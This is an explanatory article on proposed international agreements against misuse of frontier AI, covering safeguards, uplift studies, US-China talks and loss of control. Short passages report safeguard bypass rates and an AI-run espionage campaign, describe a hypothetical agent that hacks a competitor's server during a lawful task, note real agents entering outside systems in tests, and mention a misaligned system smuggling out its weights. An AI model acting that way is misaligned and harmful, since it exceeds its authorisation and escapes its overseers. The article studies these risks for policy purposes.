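# International agreements against the misuse of frontier AI: proposed regimes and their tradeoffs

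## Misuse, loss of control and the kinds of international agreement

Several governments and analysts have proposed international agreements to stop people from using advanced AI models for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The proposals range from a direct line between two governments to an international agency with inspectors. An agreement can cover only misuse, in which a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI model to cause serious harm, or it can also cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and users in ways they cannot reliably stop. An agreement limited to misuse looks easier to negotiate, but its critics say it would not address the larger danger.

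### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic, was one in the summer of 2026. Because the most capable models keep changing, a definition with a fixed numerical threshold goes out of date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with Chinese and foreign contributors, defines frontier models by capability and sets no fixed threshold for size or training computation. This definition stays current but leaves the parties to an agreement to argue over which models it covers.

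A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights takes only a file transfer.

The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, keeps the weights and gives others access through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run it privately. For example, in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, used a Chinese model on its own machines while responding to a break-in, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Open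 weights allow researchers to inspect a model, small firms to adapt it and users to keep their data on their own machines. They also allow attackers to remove the model's protections, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

Those protections are called safeguards, measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts them by where they act. Developers can train the model itself to refuse. They can add software around the model that scores conversations for likely harm, and rules that limit risky functions to vetted users. They can also guard the weights against theft. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent, the model might refuse and the developer might then close the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of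 AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. Such monitoring depends on the developer running the service, so it doesn't cover a copy of the model on an attacker's own computer.

Uplift is how much an AI model improves an attacker's chance of success compared with the other tools available:

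uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

People without the model still have textbooks, search engines and any other model within reach. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who attempt a task with the model against people who attempt it with other resources, such as the internet alone. Suppose that 10 of 100 volunteers finish a harmless stand-in task with the internet alone, and 25 of another 100 finish it with the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. But if 22 could have finished it with an older open-weight model, the new model adds only 3 points, and restricting access to it achieves little. The choice of baseline can therefore settle a policy argument before anyone has run an experiment. A baseline that includes earlier models can also mislead because, as Bengio and colleagues point out about open releases, small additions that each look acceptable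 can compound into a large one.

### Who intends the harm

Misuse differs from loss of control in that a person intends the harm and uses the model to cause it. In loss of control, the system causes harm that neither its user nor its developer intends, and they are unable to stop it.

Shah and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They define misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They also include mistakes, where the system does not know that its output will cause harm, and structural risks, where harm results from the interaction of many parties and no single one is at fault. Their definition of misuse fits a company with a criminal among its customers, but it fits poorly when a government trains its own model for attack, because the developer and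 user then want the same thing. An international agreement may have to cover such a government, which is a reason to define misuse by the deliberate harm, regardless of the developer's intent.

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, so a program just behaving oddly doesn't qualify. Such a scenario would require a system that is able to undermine oversight, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting that gives it the access and opportunity to do so.

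The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters for policy because the remedies differ. Account checks and vetted access keep malicious users away from an AI system, but they do much less when the system itself is misaligned and the people running it are the developer's own trusted staff. The remedies can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that does what people want will also do it for people who want to cause great harm. They think better techniques could in principle avoid this tradeoff. The two categories can overlap, too. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights.

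### Attackers and their weapons

Three kinds of actor can misuse frontier AI. Non-state actors are people and groups not acting for a government, from lone extremists to ransomware gangs. State-backed actors work for a government indirectly. According to CircleID, a China-linked group used Anthropic's coding assistant in September 2025 to try to break into 30 organisations around the world, with 80 to 90 percent of the work running without direct human control. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The third kind is states themselves, acting through their armed forces and intelligence services.

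In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI as three separate threats. They want to deny dangerous capabilities to terrorists, but expect rival powers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. The difference makes sense because a government can promise to stop criminals without giving up anything it uses itself, while a promise to restrain its own hackers would mean giving up a weapon. State-backed groups are hard to place in either category because their sponsors can deny supporting them.

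Misuse also differs by domain. A biological or chemical attack requires materials, equipment and a way to spread the pathogen or chemical, as well as any advice from a model. This gives societies other places to intervene, such as the companies that make DNA to order. A cyberattack can take place entirely in software, and an AI agent can carry out much of it as well as advise on it. Safeguards are also harder to set for cyberattacks, because an engineer looking for a flaw to repair asks much the same questions as an intruder, and a model that refuses both hampers defence.

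In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan also warns of deepfakes, phishing and small autonomous drones, but considers biological weapons particularly concerning. The paper is part of a collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue.

### A lawful task that ends in a break-in

The question of intent gets harder with AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to compile competitors' prices. The agent breaks into one competitor's private server, copies its price list and delivers a spreadsheet to the shopkeeper.

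Neither the shopkeeper, who wanted prices, nor the developer, who wanted a law-abiding product, intended a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to make money and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user and developer both lack criminal intent, and the law does not regard software as capable of having any. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, because a crime has occurred and nobody is held responsible. American computer-crime law has a similar gap. It requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or, in some circumstances, intentionally. In July 2026 the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) knew of no case on criminal liability for autonomous hacking by an AI agent. Courts do treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so a shopkeeper who deliberately avoided finding out how the agent worked might still be liable.

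Small changes in the facts move the case from one category to another. If the shopkeeper hinted that a break-in would be welcome, it is misuse. If a stranger redirected the agent by planting instructions on a web page, it is misuse by the stranger. If nobody wanted the break-in, it is what *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls unintentional harm, a label that depends on intent and does not imply that the damage is small. It is still not loss of control as long as the shopkeeper can switch the agent off. Real cases look much like this. When Claude models entered outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless but found no goals beyond the assigned task.

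An agreement that covers only deliberate harm would therefore miss the shopkeeper's agent. Intent would also be hard to establish, because the competitor sees an intrusion but the traces on its server don't identify the person behind the agent or the account it ran from. A government that suffered a similar intrusion would have to decide how to respond before it knew whether anyone had meant to attack it.

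### Four kinds of agreement

Proposals for AI borrow from four older kinds of agreement, which differ mainly in how much they ask of a state.

Confidence-building measures are the least demanding kind of agreement. They are voluntary steps, such as a notification or a hotline, that reduce misunderstanding between rivals. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct teletype link the following year. Neither side had to give up any weapons, and both gained a quick way to check alarming reports in exchange for a little secrecy. Chan sees a similar use for an AI hotline when a non-state group makes its attack look like another country's.

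Nonproliferation keeps a dangerous capability from spreading. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology, some assurance that their neighbours would not build the weapons either, and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The treaty addressed states, but Zheng Lefeng, writing in the same collection as Chan, argues that decades of practice under it also kept terrorists from getting nuclear weapons, through controls on materials and a duty on governments to police their own companies and citizens. Zheng doubts that all of this would work for AI, because the field is cheap to enter and the technology is commercial and already widely distributed. For AI, Hendrycks and colleagues propose controlling advanced chips, model weights and the uses that developers permit.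 A state that joined such a scheme would accept some limits on what its companies could sell and publish, in exchange for fewer capable attackers worldwide.

Arms control goes further, since the parties limit what they themselves possess. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each gave up a class of weapon in return for the other doing the same. Such a bargain lasts only while each side trusts the other to keep it, and the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that verification matters so much for AI because one-sided restraint can leave a state at a strategic disadvantage, so even a government that fears the technology will hesitate to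 limit itself on trust. O'Hanlon observes that computers and biological laboratories lack the distinctive physical footprint that made older arms control workable, and that a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention has been hard to find.

Common standards with inspection let states keep and develop a technology as long as they follow shared rules and allow outside inspection. Civil aviation works this way. States agreed on the framework in the Chicago Convention of 1944, and since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization has audited how well national authorities apply its safety rules. Each member gives up some control over its own regulations and accepts audits, and in return its aircraft and pilots can fly abroad on certificates that other members recognise. In AI, the shared rule might be a test, before wide release, of how much a new model would ease access to weapons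 of mass destruction, which is one of the examples Baker and colleagues use.

Real treaties mix these types. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for many AI proposals, and the missile treaty came with notifications and site visits.

### Why national law may not be enough

A country can already punish hackers and poisoners and regulate the AI developers on its soil, but a single attack may involve several countries. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers had links to China, the model belonged to an American company, and the 30 targets were spread around the world. A victim's government could pass a law on safeguards, but it would not bind the company that ran the model or reach the attackers. Open weights weaken national law further, because a file that is lawful to publish in one country is available in all of them.

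Attackers can also exploit differences between countries' rules. If ten countries have equally capable models and nine require strong safeguards, a careful attacker will use the tenth country's model. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage". It is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. The size of the problem depends on whether the tenth country's model is as good as the others. Most of the best models come from the United States and China, so rules shared by those two would cover a great deal at first, but their lead shrinks over time. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, which suggests that strict rules on closed models alone would provide months of protection against a given capability.

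An international agreement would still need national law, because it has no police of its own and would work through domestic statutes, regulators and courts. Many of these are not ready. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found evident gaps in the exchange of information on risks across borders.

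## The argument for agreeing on misuse first

The argument for starting with misuse, usually made with the United States and China in mind, rests on four claims. First, rival governments all want to stop terrorists and criminals from using AI in attacks. Second, rules against misuse need not cap what anyone builds, so competition can continue. Third, the harms are concrete, and existing law already forbids most of them. Fourth, narrow agreements tend to expand once they work. Each claim faces a serious objection, and the fourth is in tension with the second because an agreement that expands could come to limit what countries build.

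### A shared interest in stopping terrorists and criminals

Chan makes the usual shared-interest argument. A terrorist group could use an American or a Chinese model to attack infrastructure in either country, so both governments gain from stopping it. A participant in the unofficial dialogue between the two countries said on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that both governments clearly worry about non-state actors getting these capabilities.

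The idea entered official policy in May 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He announced it during a summit in Beijing between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious software flaws, and the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch their software.

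Washington should care about Chinese safeguards because strict American ones do little for an American victim if the attacker can use a Chinese model. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Christina Knight and Scott Singer, cites US government research in which standard methods of getting round safeguards drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for comparable American systems.

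Chris McGuire led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he grants that both countries want to keep terrorists from building a biological weapon with AI. But he thinks Beijing worries far more about falling further behind the United States and treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. His main evidence is the official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. McGuire gets some support from Bessent, who doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead.

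But one failed meeting is weak evidence about motives. Knight and Singer blame the failure on a mismatch of expertise and priorities, which different delegations might fix. Zheng Lefeng points to differing views of the threat and to the change of administration in Washington. And a government that cares more about catching up than about terrorists can still help to stop them if the sacrifice is small enough.

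### A two-state illustration

A simple example shows how cheap it has to be. The numbers are invented.

Suppose states A and B each have a model that could help attackers. A state loses 1 by guarding its model with testing, monitoring and account checks. If either state fails to guard its model, attackers use that model and both states lose 5.

| | B guards | B does not guard |
|---|---|---|
| **A guards** | A −1, B −1 | A −6, B −5 |
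| **A does not guard** | A −5, B −6 | A −5, B −5 |

If B guards, A gets −1 by guarding and −5 by not guarding, so A guards. If B doesn't guard, A suffers the attack either way and guarding only adds an expense. A then gets −6 by guarding and −5 by not guarding, so it doesn't guard. The same reasoning applies to B. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both states guard and one where neither does. In each, neither state can do better by changing its own policy alone.

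Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both states prefer −1 to −5 and neither gains by cheating, so all that each needs is enough confidence that the other will guard. Suppose A thinks that B will guard with probability p. Then:

average payoff from guarding = −1 × p − 6 × (1 − p) = 5p − 6

A gets −5 for certain if it doesn't guard. Guarding is better when p exceeds 1/5, so A can be quite suspicious of B and still do better by guarding. In a case like this, an exchange of promises and some visible activity might be enough.

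Now suppose that a state which drops its guard alone also gets a competitive gain, g. Customers might prefer a model that refuses less often, or the developer might release new models sooner. Dropping the guard now gives −5 + g, while keeping it still gives −1. The deal fails when

−5 + g > −1, which means g > 4.

Above that point each state does better by not guarding, whatever the other does, so both end up at −5, although both would prefer −1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because each state would break its promise even if it expected the other to keep its own. A smaller gain g still raises the confidence A needs that B will guard, to 1/(5 − g). With a gain of 3, A guards only if it thinks B is more likely than not to guard.

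McGuire's objection is in effect that g is large for China. The size of the loss matters too, because a state that expected to lose less than 1 from an attack wouldn't guard even if its rival did. The example also leaves out third states, whose unguarded models could undo the benefit for both.

### Letting the competition continue

Supporters of a misuse agreement expect g to stay small because the rules would leave each side free to build whatever it likes. Zheng says the objective is to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities, and that neither country would have to constrain the other's AI development. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed over arsenals and reactor sales while setting up hotlines and supporting nonproliferation. Knight and Singer cite Boeing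 and Airbus, which compete for the same customers under shared safety standards.

Both governments seem to find this attractive. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the Trump administration had flatly rejected industry calls to slow AI development but was open to talks with China on "avoiding shared risks". China's Foreign Ministry also objected to a slowdown that week. China Daily, a state newspaper, has quoted Chan's view that the two countries can compete vigorously while reducing shared risks. Washington treats talks differently from rules. It asked the G20 to write no AI rules in the same fortnight that it was preparing to discuss AI-directed attacks with Beijing, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

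A mutual limit on capability would be much harder to keep. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that the risks might warrant slowing or stopping AI progress for decades, and includes ways to locate and monitor existing AI chips. Under such a treaty, a state that secretly kept building could end up with far stronger AI than a rival that had stopped. Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). An official who believes that will assume the other side is strongly tempted to cheat. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks that agreements can help with some malicious uses of AI but that no major power will give up developing its capabilities while its adversaries advance theirs.

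The limit of 4 depends on the numbers in the example, because it is the loss that the agreement prevents minus the cost of complying. Someone who thinks that superintelligence could kill everyone puts the loss far above 5, and can expect a treaty limiting AI capabilities to survive a much larger temptation to cheat. Supporters and opponents of such a treaty therefore disagree about both the size of the danger and the gain from cheating.

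Even for misuse, it takes some care to keep safety separate from competition. Brundage and Werner concede that safety and capabilities are deeply intertwined. For example, testers who learn how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model may also learn how to get more useful work from it. Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share their methods for finding risks but not their findings. They could discuss how to organise a red team (a group that tries to defeat a model's safeguards), run laboratory studies with harmless stand-ins, and design content filters. They would not share specific tactics or anything that requires access to a model's inner workings. This protects secrets, but each government would have to take the other's test results on trust.

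Misuse rules can favour one side even if they cap neither side's AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that almost all Chinese models are open-weight. A duty to keep safeguards working after release would therefore fall mostly on China, and they expect Beijing to see pressure over open models as a disguised attempt to hold it back. Restricted access can cause the same suspicion. Anthropic's programme for letting defenders use Mythos grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Even if Americans see such restrictions as a precaution against misuse, the Chinese could easily see them as a head start for American firms.

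MacCarthy and Schonander would leave open-source policy, export controls and access to American models out of the talks. They favour "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each side adopts safeguards for its own reasons and asks for nothing in return. In the two-state example, this works as long as g is small. If g is large, neither side can hold the other to its safeguards, because neither has promised to keep them.

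### States' own attack programmes

The hardest objection to the shared-interest argument is that the governments most likely to sign an agreement carry out cyberattacks themselves. After the May summit, reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cybersecurity with Xi. He said Xi had brought up American attacks on China and added, "what they do, we do too." CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* calls this a notable concession, because American intelligence agencies describe China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States. Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign sponsored by China, remains a top concern for US officials.

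The United States is also expanding its own cyber programme. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials had previewed a strategy emphasising offensive operations and the adoption of AI. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks, has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency may therefore want to use the same models whose dangers it helps to assess.

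An agreement limited to non-state actors would avoid this conflict. Each government would keep its own hackers, so it would have little temptation to cheat. The agreement could cover ransomware gangs and lone extremists, but it would not cover state-backed groups. It also would not cover China's own AI-enabled cyberattacks and its military and intelligence operations, which McGuire thinks may soon be the largest national security threat to the United States and its allies.

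The exemption would also complicate cooperation against ordinary criminals. Chan wants the two countries to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including their prompts and patterns of behaviour. Suppose an American developer catches an account belonging to Chinese intelligence. Telling Beijing would reveal which operation had failed and how. Withholding the account would make the shared information less useful, and each side would know that the other was also withholding accounts.

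An agreement that binds states would cover more of the danger, but g would rise to the value each government places on its own hacking. In 2015 Xi and President Obama made a limited agreement of this kind, pledging that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Security firms saw fewer such thefts for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. An AI agreement might similarly ban only attacks that both sides are willing to give up, such as those on hospitals. O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough while the major powers deploy advanced technologies against one another.

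The problem is much smaller for biological and chemical weapons. The United States and China have both joined the treaties that ban them, so a rule on AI would need no exemption for government programmes, at least on paper. A government might cheat, as the Soviet Union did on a huge scale after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. But even a government with a secret weapons programme would have good reason to keep pathogens away from terrorists. The shared-interest argument is therefore stronger for biology and chemistry than for cyberattacks, although alarm about cyberattacks did most to bring the two governments together in 2026.

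### Concrete harms and existing law

Negotiators on misuse at least know what they want to prevent. An epidemic or a hospital without working computers is a disaster under any political system. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, finds that governments with very different systems have settled on the same short list of dangers: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't reliably predict or control. It describes the last as the most debated and hardest to define. That supports starting with misuse, although the list also shows that governments worry about more than misuse. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wants US-China talks to take up loss of control directly.

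Much of the law is already in place. The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to prohibit the development of such weapons on their territory. Security Council Resolution 1540, which China and the United States both voted for in 2004, requires every country to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Cybercrime law is less uniform. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and China doesn't, but both prosecute hackers at home, and Chan notes that they have cooperated to a limited degree on cybercrime and counterterrorism.

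James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) draws the opposite conclusion from this overlap. If existing treaties cover the harms, he argues, governments should amend them and may never need an agreement specifically about AI. He also thinks AI changes less than people fear. Biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and they may infect the attacker, difficulties that better designs don't remove.

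Lewis undercounts biological attacks when he lists only two, one at a salad bar and one on a subway. Japan attacked Chinese cities with plague in the 1940s, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. But he is right that an attacker needs more than a design. Only measurements of uplift can show how much of the remaining work a model makes easier.

Existing law also leaves a gap because it applies to attackers and governments but barely addresses what a developer must prevent a model from doing. Bessent said in May that everything the leading companies had done with the US government had been voluntary, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A short agreement could fill the gap by stating how existing duties apply to AI models. Resolution 1540 already requires controls on materials and equipment that could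 help a terrorist build a weapon, and governments could apply the same reasoning to a model that does part of an expert's job. Lewis recommends something close to this. The parties would still need to decide which models the agreement covered, and he doubts that anyone understands AI well enough yet to set a lasting threshold.

### Whether narrow agreements grow

GCSP argues for starting small because states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. It says they begin with practical risk reduction and build on it, as they did in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance.

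The history is more mixed than that. Disease surveillance fits the pattern. The International Health Regulations of 1969 required governments to report a handful of diseases, and a 2005 revision extended the duty to any international health emergency, but the change took 36 years and came after the SARS epidemic. In nuclear safety, states agreed to notify each other of accidents in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl, and adopted a convention on the safety of power plants in 1994. Civil aviation fits the pattern poorly, because the Paris Convention of 1919 covered airspace, aircraft registration and pilots' certificates in a single treaty when scheduled air travel had barely begun.

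In two of these cases, a disaster seems to explain much of the outcome. McGuire similarly says that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis, and that within nine months of it the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The hotline came less than two months before the test ban, so it is more likely that the crisis led to both than that the hotline led to the test ban. McGuire adds that Chinese leaders have no comparable experience to draw on.

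The talks in 2026 do offer some evidence of growth without a catastrophe. In May they covered non-state actors. In September Trump and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. By November, Bessent expected the two sides also to exchange practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only military capability for which the two countries would forgo the advantages of AI. The new understanding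 is broader than he expected but less strict, because a human can be "involved" in a decision that AI has largely shaped.

So far the list of topics has grown much faster than the list of obligations. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

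Some people oppose a narrow agreement because it might grow. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks but warns that they can drift into binding limits that hurt whichever side honours them. It gives two examples. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted battleships, and by the time Japan withdrew in 1934, the other members had spent years planning their navies around its limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly violated it. The paper argues that AI is even harder to check because it has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

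Supporters of an agreement on misuse can't fully reassure both sceptics in Washington, who want to hear that it will never limit American AI, and people worried about loss of control, who may support it only as a step towards limits. An agreement can grow by adding members or by adding restrictions. Zheng mainly wants more members, with understandings between China and the United States spreading through regional forums and the United Nations. New members wouldn't make cheating more tempting for the original two, and they would leave attackers fewer unguarded models to use. New restrictions on capability, however, would raise g for everyone. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines and release restrictions only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust, and they want any wider forum to stay "rigidly non-regulatory".

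### Conditions and timing

Lewis thinks that calls for any international agreement on AI are premature. In his view, a small number of parties must first share a perception of the threat and a belief that they must deal with it. He saw little of this when he wrote. China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, and the Trump administration preferred to focus on trade. He also suspects that China might negotiate in order to slow the United States down. In talks on conventional arms, he says, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

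Part of this is out of date, since Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings between May and November 2026. Lewis's other doubts still apply. The two presidents have agreed to talk and to warn each other, which is well short of a formal agreement with defined duties. Russia is not part of their dialogue.

Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the same collection as Chan, accepts that the two countries are strategic competitors and asks what kind of cooperation could work anyway. He sets three conditions:

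- **It should address specific problems.** Negotiators would pick particular dangerous uses, such as AI-enabled intrusions into health care networks or help with designing pathogens. They wouldn't need to agree about political values.
- **It should proceed in small, separate steps.** Both countries might adopt similar safeguards for chemical and biological outputs, arrange limited exchanges between regulators, and work through crisis scenarios together. Officials would build trust by repeated practice, and could adjust one measure without putting the rest at risk.
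- **It should be compatible with development.** Rules would target dangerous uses and leave lawful ones alone. Qi opposes broad limits on the spread of AI, which he thinks could hold back poorer countries and widen global gaps in technology.

Many in Washington would support focusing on specific problems and taking small steps, and MacCarthy and Schonander call for much the same. The condition on development is more contentious. McGuire wants to combine a safety dialogue with "maximum pressure", meaning export controls strict enough to widen the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects Beijing to negotiate in good faith only once it fears being left far behind, and to comply for fear that the United States would detect cheating and retaliate. In Qi's view, such controls would damage the basis for cooperation. They might also make cheating more valuable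 to China, because the side further behind has more to gain from catching up.

The Trump administration has not followed McGuire's advice. During the May summit, Reuters reported that the administration had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, and the talks have since expanded. This suggests China will discuss AI safety without maximum pressure. It is weaker evidence about whether China would accept a binding commitment, since neither government has yet asked the other for one that would require sacrifice.

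## How much AI helps biological and cyber attackers

An agreement on misuse is worth its drawbacks only if AI substantially helps attackers. Hackers were clearly using AI in real attacks by the end of 2026. The evidence on biological weapons came almost entirely from tests and exercises, which showed large gains on tasks done at a computer and small, uncertain gains in laboratory work.

Researchers measure the biological risk from AI by giving models the same knowledge tests as human experts and by running uplift trials, which test how much AI helps novices. Developers also combine several methods to assess their own models before release.

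### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, measures knowledge of how to solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. Virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, though they could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. The best model tested in 2025 scored 43.8 percent, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). In April 2026 Anthropic reported 57.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Its successor, Mythos 5, scored 56 percent in June.

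These scores measure the model alone. They show that good advice is available, but a novice still has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the physical work.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use such advice. In the study, 57 people worked on computer-based biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. In some attempts the novices had only the internet, and in others they could also use leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

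Access to the models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a little more than a threefold increase. The paper's headline figure, that aided novices were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Aided novices beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, including the virology test.

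The gain was smaller where novices already had good information. On one long virology task, all the novices received the key scientific paper, and those with a model did about as well as those without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the key paper removed the need to search the literature, but they made a mistake in the task's instructions, which weakens the result. Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so more skilled users might have gained more.

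Planning an attack is harder than answering questions about biology. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest planning studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The Amazon-led team had 527 non-experts, about 140 of them working on biology, write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, on paper only. One group had a search engine, another had an unreleased frontier model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

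The team counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four. This strict rule makes false alarms less likely, but it could miss a real gain that appeared only in new plans or only in revised ones. Amazon added safeguards against the radiological risk before releasing the model more widely, and the model stayed below the thresholds in a follow-up test.

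The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a 2025 Anthropic trial with a more worrying result. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say that it contributed to the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. With groups that small, one or two unusually able participants could change the result substantially. The institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, listed no such trial for the six other developers it reviewed.

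A trial's baseline also determines what the trial can measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 trial in which the developer Reflection compared novices using its Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The comparison estimates how much releasing Beam would add to the danger, but not how much AI already helps novices, because both groups used AI. The trial was small, and its result was not statistically significant.

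### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. In the trial, 153 novices worked on five laboratory tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used does not cause disease. About half the novices had only the internet. The rest also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that usually block dangerous requests. Both groups received safety training but no other laboratory training.

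Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The uplift, as defined earlier, was −1.4 percentage points. With so few successes, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

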